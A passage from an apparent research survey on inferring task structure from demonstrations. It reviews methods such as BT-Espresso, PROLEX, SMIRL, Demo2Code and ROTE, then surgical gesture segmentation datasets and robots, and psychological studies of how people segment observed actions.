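A third demonstration can overturn this. Suppose the cup is now on the plate. The demonstrator starts to lift the plate, the cup tips over, and the demonstrator puts the plate back and moves the cup first. The order matters here, but "cup before plate" cannot be the rule, because the second demonstration violated it without trouble. All three demonstrations fit the precondition that the plate can be picked up only when nothing is on it. A learner cannot find this rule if it only deletes conflicting pairs, and it cannot express the rule without a predicate for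 "on top of".

Deleting pairs can also remove too many constraints or too few. If one careless demonstrator wipes the table before moving the plate, the learner loses a genuine constraint. The learner also keeps a false constraint whenever two actions that could go in either order happen to occur in the same order in every demonstration. With three demonstrations in random order, the probability of this is 1/4 for each pair. Six objects form 15 pairs, so the learner would keep about four false constraints on average.

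Gustavsson and colleagues saw this effect when they taught a robot to place cubes in marked positions in a box. The order did not matter, but the demonstrations covered only a few of the possible orders. The resulting tree had 603 nodes, compared with 101 in a tree for building two towers. The robot could still complete the task despite the false constraints.

### Behavior trees from demonstrations

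The most direct way to learn a behavior tree is to copy each recording into its own branch, but according to *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), such trees quickly become very large. Gustavsson and colleagues cite one for the video game StarCraft with more than 50,000 nodes.

French, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Behavior Trees from Demonstration*, first trained a decision tree to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state. Their algorithm, BT-Espresso, then converts the decision tree into a behavior tree and simplifies the logic. For example, it reduces "the cup is on the table and the lamp is on, or the cup is on the table and the lamp is off" to "the cup is on the table".

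BT-Espresso uses only the current state, so it cannot detect sequences of actions, as Wathieu, Groechel and colleagues explain in *RE:BT-Espresso* (2022). In the corridor, it could not learn to go right from cell 4 on the way out and left on the way back. Their version adds the last different action to the data and uses it to suggest sequences and loops, which a user can add to the tree. They generated demonstrations from known behavior trees and compared 234 inferred subtrees with the originals. Their version was closer to the original than BT-Espresso on 54 subtrees, tied on 178 and was worse on 2.

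Gustavsson and colleagues instead start from the goal and work backward. To place a cup on a tray, the robot must be holding the cup, so it must first pick it up, which requires an open gripper. Each requirement becomes a condition with a fallback action that achieves it. One demonstration is enough to build a tree, but that tree works only from the same starting arrangement, because the clustering needs at least three demonstrations.

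Fourteen employees of ABB, a robotics company, each guided a robot arm three times through building a tower of three cubes and putting a fourth cube in a box. Two were excluded because they misunderstood the task or tried to trick the system. Of the remaining twelve, seven produced trees that succeeded in all five test runs, four produced trees that sometimes failed, and one produced a tree that did not work because the algorithm measured positions from the wrong object.

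The four partial failures came from choosing predicates that did not capture what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Three people labeled their actions as "drop" instead of "place" when stacking the cubes. The condition for "drop" was looser and could be true when the cubes only lay close together, so the robot might not rebuild a collapsed tower. The movements were fine, and correcting the labels fixed the trees.

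### Loops and branches from one demonstration

In *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks*, Patton, Rahmani and colleagues (2023) infer complete programs. In their example, a hotel worker visits two rooms and puts each room's dirty sheets in that room's laundry bin. One room has one dirty sheet and one clean sheet, and the other has two dirty sheets.

The tool PROLEX replaces each object with its type, so that "grab sheet 1" and "grab sheet 3" become the same symbol. It then looks for short patterns that match the resulting string. A repeated part of the pattern becomes a loop, and an optional part becomes an "if". This gives a sketch of the program without its details.

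PROLEX fills in the program's details by searching. The worker grabbed only three of the four sheets, so the program needs a condition that picks out those three. Many conditions could fit, so PROLEX ranks them with BERT, a small language model. BERT ranks "dirty" above a condition about color because dirt is more closely related to laundry bins.

Patton and colleagues tested PROLEX on 40 household tasks in three simulated environments, with one demonstration per task. Within two minutes, it found a program that reproduced the demonstration for 80% of the tasks. In 81% of those, the program was equivalent to the intended one, so PROLEX succeeded on about 65% of tasks overall. Without the sketches, it solved none of the tasks. GPT-3.5 also solved none when given the full environment, but this is weak evidence about current language models. The demonstrations were generated by running the intended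 programs, so they contained no human mistakes.

Most of PROLEX's wrong programs resulted from something the demonstration did not show. If every sheet in both rooms had been dirty, "take every sheet" would have fitted the demonstration as well as "take every dirty sheet". PROLEX can infer a condition only if the demonstrator acts on some objects of a type and leaves others alone. Likewise, if there is only one bed, it may not infer a loop over beds. PROLEX was more accurate in more complicated environments, because fewer wrong programs acted on exactly the right objects by chance.

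### Learning a reward machine

Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the structure of a reward machine before inferring any rewards. Their method, SMIRL, looks for a machine whose state makes the next label as predictable as possible, by minimizing

$$\sum_t \log |N(u_t, \ell_t)|$$

Here uₜ is the machine's state, ℓₜ is the current label, and N is the set of labels that ever follow that combination in the demonstrations.

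In the corridor walk, the cell numbers can serve as labels. With a one-state machine, cell 3 is followed once by cell 4 and once by cell 2, and cell 4 is followed once by cell 5 and once by cell 3. The walker leaves each of these cells twice, so the total is 4 log 2 = 2.77. If the machine instead changes state when the walker reaches cell 5, every next label is certain and the total is zero. Maximum entropy IRL can then infer a reward for each combination of machine state and label.

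Saqur and colleagues tested SMIRL on delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and visiting four places in order. It learned all four, while two standard IRL methods failed on all of them. All three methods succeeded on a simpler task with one destination. This is good evidence that the added memory matters, but the standard methods had no memory, so they could not represent the harder tasks. SMIRL also received the relevant labels and a limit on the machine's size.

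### Demonstrations, language models and code

A language model can write a program without an explicit search. *Demo2Code* (Wang, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-3.5 an instruction, such as "make a burger", and demonstrations written as lists of changing predicates. The model summarizes each demonstration repeatedly until only steps such as "cook" and "stack" remain, then combines the summaries into a detailed specification. From this it writes a short program that calls functions it has not yet defined. It then defines those functions, and any new ones they call, until the only calls left are to the robot's existing commands.

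This table shows how often the code achieved the required subgoals and respected the constraints. For the dishwashing videos, a person checked the code.

| Tasks | Instruction only | Demonstrations only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving blocks and cylinders | 19% | 81% | 88% |
| Simulated cooking | 29% | 38% | 59% |
| Washing dishes, 7 recordings | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

Demonstrations supply details that instructions leave out, such as whether someone soaps all the dishes before rinsing any. But Demo2Code was poor at learning preferences about order. Eight of the cooking tasks specified whether the lettuce or the patty went on top and when to stack them, and it passed only two. Both required putting the patty on top and stacking immediately.

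Extra predicates did more harm than missing ones. Randomly removing 10% of the predicates did not lower the overall cooking score, but adding predicates to the dishwashing recordings reduced successes from five to two.

*Video-to-BT* (2025) generates behavior trees for assembly from videos of people, and *BTGenBot-2* (2026) uses small language models to generate them. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) evaluates off-the-shelf coding agents that write robot programs, and describes others that improve their code by running it. Running the code shows whether it completes the task, but not whether it does so the way a demonstrator prefers, such as rinsing dishes one by one rather than all at the end.

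### Predicting people with programs

An inferred program can also predict what someone will do next. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that much everyday behavior follows routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Their method, ROTE, asks a language model to write many short Python programs that could explain a recording. It then weights each program λ by how well it predicts the observed actions:

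$$P(\lambda \mid \text{recording}) \propto P(\lambda) \prod_i P(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here oᵢ is what the observer sees at step i. The action the program predicts has probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on simulated agents following ten handwritten scripts, on people, and on language-model agents doing simulated housework. They compared it with a language model that predicted actions directly and with AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs. These are the best results for each method across three small language models:

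| Behavior | ROTE | Direct prediction | AutoToM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted agents, several moves ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several moves ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household agents, next action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

With six possible actions, random guessing would predict about 17% of the people's moves, so neither alternative did better than chance there. But AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, which suggests that those two models were too weak to run it properly. So the comparison is poor evidence against inferring goals.

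ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately as other people did. However, the people it predicted were acting out the ten scripts, such as patrolling the grid, which favors a method that infers scripts. Human observers were much better than ROTE at predicting moves in some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

A program can also predict well without revealing a goal. In the corridor, "walk right to the wall, then left to the wall, and repeat" predicts all six moves, just as two successive goals do. The two explanations make different predictions only after the walker reaches cell 1, when the routine would continue but the goals are complete. Jha and colleagues say that ROTE predicts actions, not beliefs and goals, and that it remains to be tested whether its programs match how people understand each other.

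### Known hierarchy, unknown goal

Sometimes an observer already knows how tasks break down and needs to infer only which one is under way. Zhang and colleagues do this with an HTN. They model a person as breaking the goal down into actions N, choosing an executable order π, and having completed part of it when the observer sees the actions o:

$$P(o \mid g) = \sum_{N,\pi} P(N \mid g)\, P(\pi \mid N)\, P(o \mid \pi)$$

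Cheaper methods are more likely in the first stage, in line with experiments on how people plan. In the second, each available action is equally likely. (The full formula also corrects for choices that lead to dead ends.)

Suppose an observer sees someone pick up the cup and place it on the tray. The goal could be to put away the cup, which takes two actions, or to clear the table, which takes five. If the person is equally likely to have completed any number of the actions, including none, the probability of having completed exactly two is 1/3 under the first goal and 1/6 under the second. If someone clearing the table is equally likely to start with the cup or the plate, the second figure halves to 1/12. With equal priors, putting away the cup is then four times as likely as clearing the table.

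Adding up the probabilities of every possible plan is usually impractical, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the sum. For each goal, they divide the probability of a plan that includes the observations by the probability of a plan made without regard to them. In this example, both plans for clearing the table include the same factor of 1/2 for starting with the cup. That factor cancels, and the ratio between the two goals falls from four to two. The approximation can therefore underestimate the evidence against goals that allow many orders.

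They tested the method on simulated cooking with more than 1,000 possible combinations of dishes, comparing it with an earlier HTN method that returns a single answer:

| Share of actions seen | Earlier method | New method, first choice | New method, top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

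Zhang and colleagues emphasize the top-three results, which allow the new method three guesses and the earlier method only one. The new method's first choice was better than the earlier method's guess early on, but worse once most of the actions were visible. The simulated cooks always used the optimal plan, which suits the earlier method, so the results might differ with people.

Stray actions cause a more serious problem. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "add milk" into a recording of someone making spaghetti carbonara, the earlier method inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they inserted an extra "add spaghetti" for a different pot, the earlier method found no explanation. In theory, the new method can treat such an action as irrelevant and still assign carbonara some probability. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they had no planner that allowed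 unexplained actions.

### Steps that nobody demonstrated

Language models can also add steps that weren't demonstrated, because they have learned what a task usually includes. Given a recording of someone clearing a table, a model might write code that includes rinsing the dishes, even if the person didn't rinse them. Wang and colleagues warn that language models can invent facts and recommend giving the models feedback when they fail.

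The same background knowledge helped PROLEX choose "dirty" over color. But if the clean sheet in the hotel had also been the only folded one, "take the unfolded sheets" would have fitted the recording equally well. PROLEX would then have chosen between the two using only BERT's ranking.

Comparing a program's actions with the recording can catch some invented steps. PROLEX rejects any program that does not reproduce the demonstration, so it would reject one that rinsed dishes when the demonstrator had not. ROTE would give such a program less weight. Neither check can detect an invented branch that the recording never triggers. If no cup was broken in the demonstration, adding "if the cup is broken, throw it away" changes none of the program's actions there. A learner could list the branches that no demonstration has triggered and ask the demonstrator about them before a robot uses the program.

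## Segmenting robotic surgery into gestures and subtasks

Most of the reference labels discussed so far came from simulators or from the researchers who built the methods. Robotic surgery offers a better test because surgeons already divide operations into named parts, and people have labeled recordings with those names.

Hutchinson, Reyes and colleagues (2022), in *COMPASS*, arrange the parts in levels. Stitching during the removal of a prostate illustrates them:

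| Level | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Procedure | remove the prostate |
| Step | control the bleeding from nearby blood vessels |
| Task | stitch the vessels closed |
| Gesture | push the needle through the tissue |
| Motion primitive | grasp the needle with the right instrument |

Other researchers segment surgery at other levels, such as the "phase", a large part of an operation. The Cholec80 dataset, one of several in *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026), labels the phase in every video frame of 80 gallbladder removals.

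*Joint Surgical Gesture and Task Classification with Multi-Task and Multimodal Learning* (2018) describes gestures as the smallest units of intentional movement that serve a specific goal. Labeling a gesture therefore means judging what the subgoal is, whereas a motion primitive records only a physical event, such as an instrument closing on a needle.

### The JIGSAWS recordings

The standard dataset for surgical gestures is JIGSAWS (the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set). Eight surgeons used a da Vinci surgical robot to perform three training exercises on a bench-top model, about five times each. The dataset has 39 recordings of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 28 of passing a needle through rings. The recordings average about 90 seconds.

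Each recording has stereo video and motion data at 30 frames per second. The motion data describe the two controls in the surgeon's hands and the two instruments they move. Each of these four has 19 variables for its position, orientation, velocity and gripper angle, which makes 76 numbers per frame.

The surgeons reported their own experience with surgical robots. Novices had less than 10 hours, intermediates 10 to 100, and experts more than 100. All eight were right-handed.

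The labels come from a vocabulary of 15 gestures, including "positioning needle", "pushing needle through tissue" and "pulling suture with left hand". Ten of the 15 occur in suturing. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, a single annotator assigned the labels by watching the videos and consulting a surgeon.

### Scoring the order of gestures

Frame accuracy can hide serious errors in a sequence of gestures. Suppose 100 frames contain four gestures: position the needle (frames 1–20), push it (21–50), pull it (51–80) and transfer it to the other hand (81–100). Model A mislabels frames 37–41, in the middle of the push, as "position" and labels the rest correctly. Model B gets the order right but places each boundary five frames late.

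The edit score compares only the order of the labels. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the predicted sequence P into the true sequence G:

$$\text{edit score} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{edit}(G,P)}{\max(|G|,|P|)}\right) \times 100$$

Model A's sequence is position, push, position, push, pull, transfer. Deleting two of these six labels gives the true sequence, so the score is (1 − 2/6) × 100 = 67.

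Segmental F1 also depends on timing. A predicted segment is a hit if its intersection over union with a true segment of the same gesture exceeds a threshold, which is 10% for F1@10. Each true segment can count toward only one hit. Model A has four hits among six predicted segments and four true ones, so its F1@10 is 2 × 4/(6 + 4) = 0.8.

| | Frame accuracy | Edit score | F1@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
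| Model A, one spurious interruption | 95% | 67 | 0.80 |
| Model B, late boundaries | 85% | 100 | 1.00 |

Edit scores from different papers are not always comparable. As *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* explains, some researchers divide the edit distance by the largest number of segments in any true sequence in the dataset. If that number were 20, Model A would score 90 instead of 67.

### New trials and new surgeons

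Researchers test models on JIGSAWS by holding out either one trial from each surgeon or every trial by one surgeon. The second test is harder because surgeons differ in style as well as skill. Novices make repeated attempts and small adjustments, while experts usually move faster and more smoothly. A model can do well on new trials by familiar surgeons partly by learning their habits, so holding out a surgeon better tests whether it has learned the structure of the task.

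Ahmidi and colleagues compared early methods under both schemes in a 2017 benchmark. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* collects those results and later ones, up to 2020. These are for suturing:

| Method | Year | Accuracy, new trials | Accuracy, new surgeons | Edit score, new surgeons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden Markov model | 2009 | 82.2% | 74.0% | |
| Skip-chain conditional random field | 2015 | 85.2% | 81.7% | |
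| Same, with learned motion filters | 2016 | | 83.5% | 76.9 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 2016 | | 79.6% | 85.8 |
| Convolutional network with attention | 2020 | | 90.1% | 89.9 |

Hidden Markov models capture only short-range patterns. A conditional random field models the labels given the data, without modeling how the data arose, and the skip-chain version also links moments that are further apart. A temporal convolutional network applies layers of filters to the whole recording, so it can use much longer patterns. In 2016 this gave a lower frame accuracy than the best random field but a much better edit score, so the main improvement was in the order of the gestures. Multi-stage networks add later stages that correct the labels from earlier ones.

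All these methods learned from labeled recordings to recognize gestures that people had already defined, which is easier than discovering a decomposition. An unsupervised method from 2017 reached only 49.7% accuracy and an edit score of 32.8. Transition state clustering did better when it combined motion with video, but it was scored by mutual information, so its results are hard to compare with those in the table. DDO's 72% agreement with surgical annotations is not comparable either, because it is the share of boundaries within 300 milliseconds of the annotated position.

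A recurrent network achieved 70.4% accuracy with one labeled recording and 82.4% with seven. A little labeling therefore helps a lot, probably in part because the motion alone doesn't determine which distinctions the annotator cared about.

### Real operations

The JIGSAWS videos have no blood or camera movement. *SAR-RARP50* (Psychogyios, Colleoni and colleagues, 2024) presents recordings from 50 real prostate removals by eight surgeons, ranging from junior trainees to experienced consultants. Each recording shows the surgeon stitching a group of blood vessels, which takes between about 2 and 12 minutes. The vocabulary has seven gestures and an "other" label.

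In a 2022 competition, teams trained on 40 of these operations and tested on the other ten. The best entry reached 81.5% accuracy and an F1@10 of 0.841. An entry using a two-stage temporal convolutional network reached 69.0% and 0.707.

Accuracy varied widely between operations. The winner was 91.7% accurate on an operation by an experienced consultant, which had little bleeding and a regular series of gestures, but 69.0% accurate on one by a junior trainee, which had more bleeding and a less regular sequence.

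The competition also showed why accuracy alone is not enough. In a contest to label gestures and instruments together, one entry had an accuracy of 78.3% and an F1@10 score of 0.365, while another had an accuracy of 77.5% and an F1@10 score of 0.823. The first entry almost certainly split gestures into many spurious segments, as Model A did on a smaller scale.

Gestures can be short. *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition* (2025) describes videos of another part of the same operation, in which surgeons separate the prostate from nearby nerves. Ten minutes of video contain about 270 gestures, which last two seconds on average.

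### How far do annotators agree?

Hutchinson and colleagues asked three people to label some of the JIGSAWS recordings again. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If annotators disagree on 20% of frames when chance would produce 80%, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

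The annotators labeled gestures, motion primitives and the physical "context", which means what each instrument is holding or touching and how far the task has progressed:

| Task | Context | Motion primitives | Gestures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suturing | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Needle passing | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Knot tying | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Annotators agreed well about what was touching what, but poorly about which gesture was under way. Gestures are harder to label partly because an annotator has to anticipate the surgeon's next action to decide when the current gesture has ended. The need to infer intention doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because agreement on motion primitives was also low. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that motion primitives are difficult to label because they are so short.

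The gesture figures probably underestimate how much trained annotators would agree. One of the three people matched the original JIGSAWS gesture labels on 65% of frames, but the other two matched them on only 35% and 27%. The original labels also have problems. Hutchinson and colleagues cite one group that made 12 corrections to them, and in their own earlier work on surgical errors, they found a significant discrepancy in how the annotator had marked certain gestures.

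For SAR-RARP50, a surgeon and a machine learning researcher designed the vocabulary, and a trained researcher assigned the labels. Psychogyios and colleagues justify this by reporting that clinicians and non-clinicians did not differ in how they interpreted the gestures. That is more reassuring about what the gestures mean than about exactly where one ends and the next begins.

### One stitch, several vocabularies

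Datasets also divide the same activity differently. SAR-RARP50 treats tying a knot as one gesture, whereas JIGSAWS treats it as a separate exercise with several gestures. JIGSAWS distinguishes pulling the thread with the left hand from pulling it with the right, but SAR-RARP50's gestures describe both hands together. A model that learned one dataset's gestures can therefore appear wrong when judged against another's labels, even if it divides the task sensibly.

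COMPASS tries to unify the datasets by describing physical changes. Its annotators record the context as a short code, and a program translates each change into one of six motion primitives: touch, untouch, grasp, release, push and pull. This is an example from needle passing:

| Context | What is happening | Next motion primitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 05202 | left instrument touches the ring, right one holds the needle in the ring | left stops touching the ring |
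| 00202 | right instrument holds the needle | left grasps the needle |
| 20202 | both hold the needle | right releases it |
| 20002 | left instrument holds the needle in the ring | left pulls the needle |
| 20000 | the needle is out of the ring | |

The first two digits show what the left instrument is holding and touching, the next two show the same for the right instrument, and the last shows the state of the needle. Like the programs in the previous section, the code turns a recording into statements that are true or false.

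This allowed Hutchinson and colleagues to combine six tasks from three datasets, totaling 286 recordings, nearly three times as many as in JIGSAWS alone. Context labels from non-surgeons also agreed well with those from surgeons, with an alpha of 0.86 or more on every task. However, the new labels leave out the purpose of each action. Grasping the needle is the same primitive whether the surgeon is picking it up, passing it across or recovering from a failed attempt. Hutchinson and colleagues did not try to convert the primitives back into gestures, partly because surgeons' errors complicate the relationship between the two.

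### What a score of 90% can show

Suppose two careful annotators' boundaries in the nerve-separation videos each differ by half a second. With 270 gestures in ten minutes, their labels would disagree for about 135 of the 600 seconds. A model that reproduced one annotator's labels would therefore match the other's only about 78% of the time. F1@10 would barely change because it tolerates small shifts, so it is the better measure where boundaries are uncertain.

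But a model can match the benchmark's labels more closely than other human annotators do. The best network in the table matched 90% of the JIGSAWS suturing labels, while the best of Hutchinson and colleagues' three annotators matched 65% across the three tasks. The network could learn the original annotator's habits from dozens of labeled recordings. A higher score may therefore mean only that a model reproduces one person's conventions better. To find out, researchers would need several trained annotators to label the same test recordings independently.

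### Skill and errors

Imperfect gesture labels can still be useful. *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition* builds on earlier work that found a link between the gestures surgeons used while separating the nerves and patients' rates of erectile dysfunction afterward. That link is evidence that the labels capture something medically relevant, whether or not they match how surgeons think about their own movements.

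Researchers also use gestures to assess skill, since repeated attempts at the same gesture can reveal inexperience. But *SurgFusion-Net* (2026) notes that results on JIGSAWS vary considerably with the exercise, of which there are three, and with how data is held out. It adds two datasets, RAH-skill and RARP-skill, to cover visual difficulties that JIGSAWS lacks.

For error detection, *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (2021) separates mistakes in performing a gesture from mistakes in the sequence, such as leaving a gesture out. Sequence mistakes can be detected only by breaking the task into gestures. *Think Step by Step* (2024) uses these error labels to train a detector that receives descriptions of the possible gestures, but not the correct gesture for each frame.

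Errors covered 65% of frames in the surgeons' first trials and 43% in their fifth. Errors this frequent could mislead methods that infer subgoals from behavior, since most of them assume a fairly reliable demonstrator. If a surgeon repeatedly misses the insertion point, a method such as BNIRL could mistake the places where the needle went for the surgeon's intended targets.

### A robot that removes gallbladders

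The most ambitious use of surgical subtasks is to have a robot perform them. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a system to carry out part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs. The robot has to clip a duct and an artery and then cut them. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* describes this as a sequence of 17 tasks, including grabbing the gallbladder and positioning the clips.

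SRT-H has two levels. The high-level policy takes the scene as input and produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects between them. The low-level policy turns the selected instruction into movements.

Corrections matter because errors accumulate. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 95% of the time and the robot could not recover from a failure, it would complete the whole sequence only 42% of the time. According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the researchers therefore recorded both ordinary demonstrations of the task and corrective ones, in which the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

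The training data consisted of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. The robot succeeded on all eight unseen test gallbladders without human intervention, although it was slower than a surgeon. This is a strong result for such a long task, but eight trials leave a lot of uncertainty. A system with a true success rate of 63% would succeed in all eight trials about once in every 40 such tests. The organs were also outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or breathing.

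SRT-H infers which subtask comes next, but it does not discover the subtasks, which people supplied. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reports that the training videos lasted 17 hours and had captions describing the individual steps. The 18,000 demonstrations therefore averaged about 3.4 seconds each, so the researchers must have divided the procedure into short pieces before training. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the system first predicts the phase of the surgery and then what the robot should do.

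### Surgical robots in 2026

Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 780 hours of medical robot recordings in *Open-H-Embodiment* and used most of them to train GR00T-H, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. They tested it on a silicone pad, where a complete stitch consisted of picking up the needle, handing it over, pushing it through, extracting it and tying a knot. All 20 attempts completed the handover, 12 completed the push and 5 completed the knot. None of the three competing models completed a stitch.

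The researchers divided suturing on pork belly into 29 subtasks and tested GR00T-H ten times on each. It succeeded 64% of the time on average. It picked up the needle every time but cut the thread in only two of ten attempts at one cutting step and three of ten at the other. Because the researchers tested the subtasks separately, 64% is not the success rate for a complete suture. If success at the two cuts were independent, the robot would complete both only 6% of the time, even if every other subtask succeeded.

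*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) moved to live animals. Surgeons demonstrated with sensor-fitted instruments, so collecting the demonstrations did not require a robot. The resulting policy removed the appendix in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped the robot arm before the policy could act.

*SurgeCount* (2026), which deals with counting surgical sponges at the end of an operation, comes closer to inferring structure. Its system learns where one subtask ends and the next begins, and checks the result at each boundary so it can retry a failed grasp before moving on. But when the researchers gave the system only the goal and the learned skills, without the written protocol, it did not recover the rules the procedure has to follow.

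## How people segment the actions they watch

Surgical annotators choose from a fixed list of gestures, but psychologists have studied how people segment actions without one, using a task that Newtson developed in 1973. As Hard, Recchia and Tversky explain in *The shape of action* (2011), people watch a video of an ongoing activity and press a key whenever they think one unit of action has ended and another has begun, without being told what the units are.

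### How well viewers agree

People differ widely in how many boundaries they mark. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, analyzed a version of the task in which 205 people listened to a seven-and-a-half-minute story. Listeners marked 26 boundaries on average, but individual totals ranged from 3 to 86. Even so, there were 19 moments when many of them pressed the key at about the same time, and 20 when the same people segmented the story again.

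Researchers commonly measure agreement by correlating each person's boundaries with the average of everyone else's, as in *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* (2025). *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* (Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues, 2026) puts the reliability of human boundaries for videos of everyday activities at about 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

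Viewers can mark actions more precisely when they know which ones to look for. Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale*, asked two raters to mark the start and end of scripted actions such as washing the face or flossing. The median difference between the times they marked was 1.4 seconds.

Experimenters can also ask viewers to mark the largest or the smallest meaningful units. In *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001) had people segment videos of activities into coarse and fine units on separate viewings. The results supported a hierarchy in which small units are parts of larger ones, and the hierarchy was stronger when people described the activity as they watched.

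Some coarse boundaries would fall near fine ones by chance. In a five-minute video with 20 fine boundaries, 40 of the 300 seconds are within one second of a fine boundary, so a coarse boundary placed at random has a 13% chance of being that close to one. If four of the video's five coarse boundaries are that close, chance is a poor explanation, because a match that good would happen by chance in only about one in 700 videos.

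None of these figures measures whether viewers' boundaries match the actor's goals. If a courier stops at a gate to read a message, every viewer may mark a boundary there, even though the courier's goal has not changed. *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action* (Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which viewers' boundaries did correspond to the actor's goals. That is reassuring for everyday activities, where viewers and actors usually know the same routines, but the correspondence may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

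### Boundaries where prediction fails

Event segmentation theory, which Zacks and colleagues proposed in 2007, explains event boundaries in terms of prediction. The viewer uses a mental model of the current event to predict what will happen next. While someone is washing dishes, the viewer expects another plate, another rinse and another trip to the rack, and these predictions are mostly correct. When the person dries their hands and picks up a phone, the predictions fail. Once the prediction error passes a threshold, the viewer replaces the model and perceives a boundary.

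In this theory, the actor's goals matter indirectly, because actions that serve the same goal tend to follow one another predictably. The viewer does not need to know what those goals are.

### Boundaries where the next motion is hard to guess

Another account comes from research on how infants find words in continuous speech. Syllables within a word predict one another better than syllables on either side of a word boundary, and the same may be true of motions within an action.

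Suppose a video shows someone handling a bottle in this order:

B L R T F D P E C T F D B L R P E C B L R

The letters stand for blowing into the bottle (B), looking inside (L), reading the label (R), twirling it (T), feeling its side (F), drinking (D), poking a finger in (P), emptying it (E) and cleaning the top (C). The transition probability from one motion to another is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of times } y \text{ follows } x}{\text{number of times any motion follows } x}$$

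| Motion | What follows it | Transition probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | L three times | 1 |
| L | R three times | 1 |
| R | T once, P once | 0.5 each |
| D | P once, B once | 0.5 each |
| C | T once, B once | 0.5 each |

The four motions missing from the table (T, F, P and E) each have only one successor. Cutting the stream wherever the probability drops below 1 therefore gives three repeated actions: B L R, T F D and P E C.

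Baldwin, Andersson and colleagues showed in *Segmenting dynamic human action via statistical structure* (2008) that adults notice such regularities. After watching a stream of this kind, people could distinguish its actions from "part-actions" such as L R T, which cross a boundary between actions, and from "non-actions", whose motions had never occurred together.

*Babies Catch a Break* (2011) reports that infants aged 7 to 9 months track statistical probabilities in continuous events. In a 2014 experiment by Stahl and colleagues, infants of the same age looked longer at part-actions than at actions, presumably because the part-actions seemed less familiar. This is evidence that infants group motions, but it doesn't show that they understand what the motions are for. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that such low-level cues could help infants identify meaningful actions before they have a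 mature understanding of other people's minds.

### Actions and their effects

Earlier experiments on statistical segmentation asked people to judge short sequences after they had finished watching. Buchsbaum and colleagues also asked participants to mark boundaries while they watched. They arranged clips of 12 bottle motions into four actions of three motions each, so the transition probability between motions was 1 within an action and about 1/3 between actions. After watching 23 minutes of these sequences, 43 students marked boundaries in a new ten-minute excerpt.

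The students placed 48% of their boundaries between actions, compared with the 33% expected from random key presses, and 21 of them individually did significantly better than chance. The statistics therefore helped, but most students still misplaced many boundaries.

Pooling people's answers improved accuracy. In an online version with 36 participants, only 41% of individual boundaries were correct, compared with 77% of the places where unusually many people had pressed the key. Using only the participants who had beaten chance raised this to 91%, although selecting people by their scores on the same test inflates the figure.

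In another experiment, students watched the video without sound after learning that certain actions made the bottle play a musical sound. They rated the actions as more likely to cause the sound than part-actions or non-actions. A separate group rated the actions as "going together" better. But the researchers had assembled the actions arbitrarily from separate clips, and the actions in one version of the video were non-actions in the other. Viewers therefore found meaning in sequences that no actor had planned, so observers can agree on an interpretation and still be wrong about what the actor planned.

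Buchsbaum and colleagues explain the result with a Bayesian model that infers actions and causes together. Each type of action has a small probability π of being a cause. A cause produces the effect with a high probability ω, and the effect follows anything else with a very low probability ε. For an action whose effects the viewer cannot observe, the probability of the effect is

$$\pi\omega + (1-\pi)\epsilon$$

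With π = 0.1, ω = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.091, compared with 0.001 for a sequence that is not a complete action. Recognizing a sequence as an action is therefore enough to make it a better candidate for a cause.

People also use the effects of actions to infer which motions belong together. In a third video, all possible three-motion sequences were about equally common, but the bottle played a sound after one of them. Participants rated this sequence as going together better than the others, but not as more familiar.

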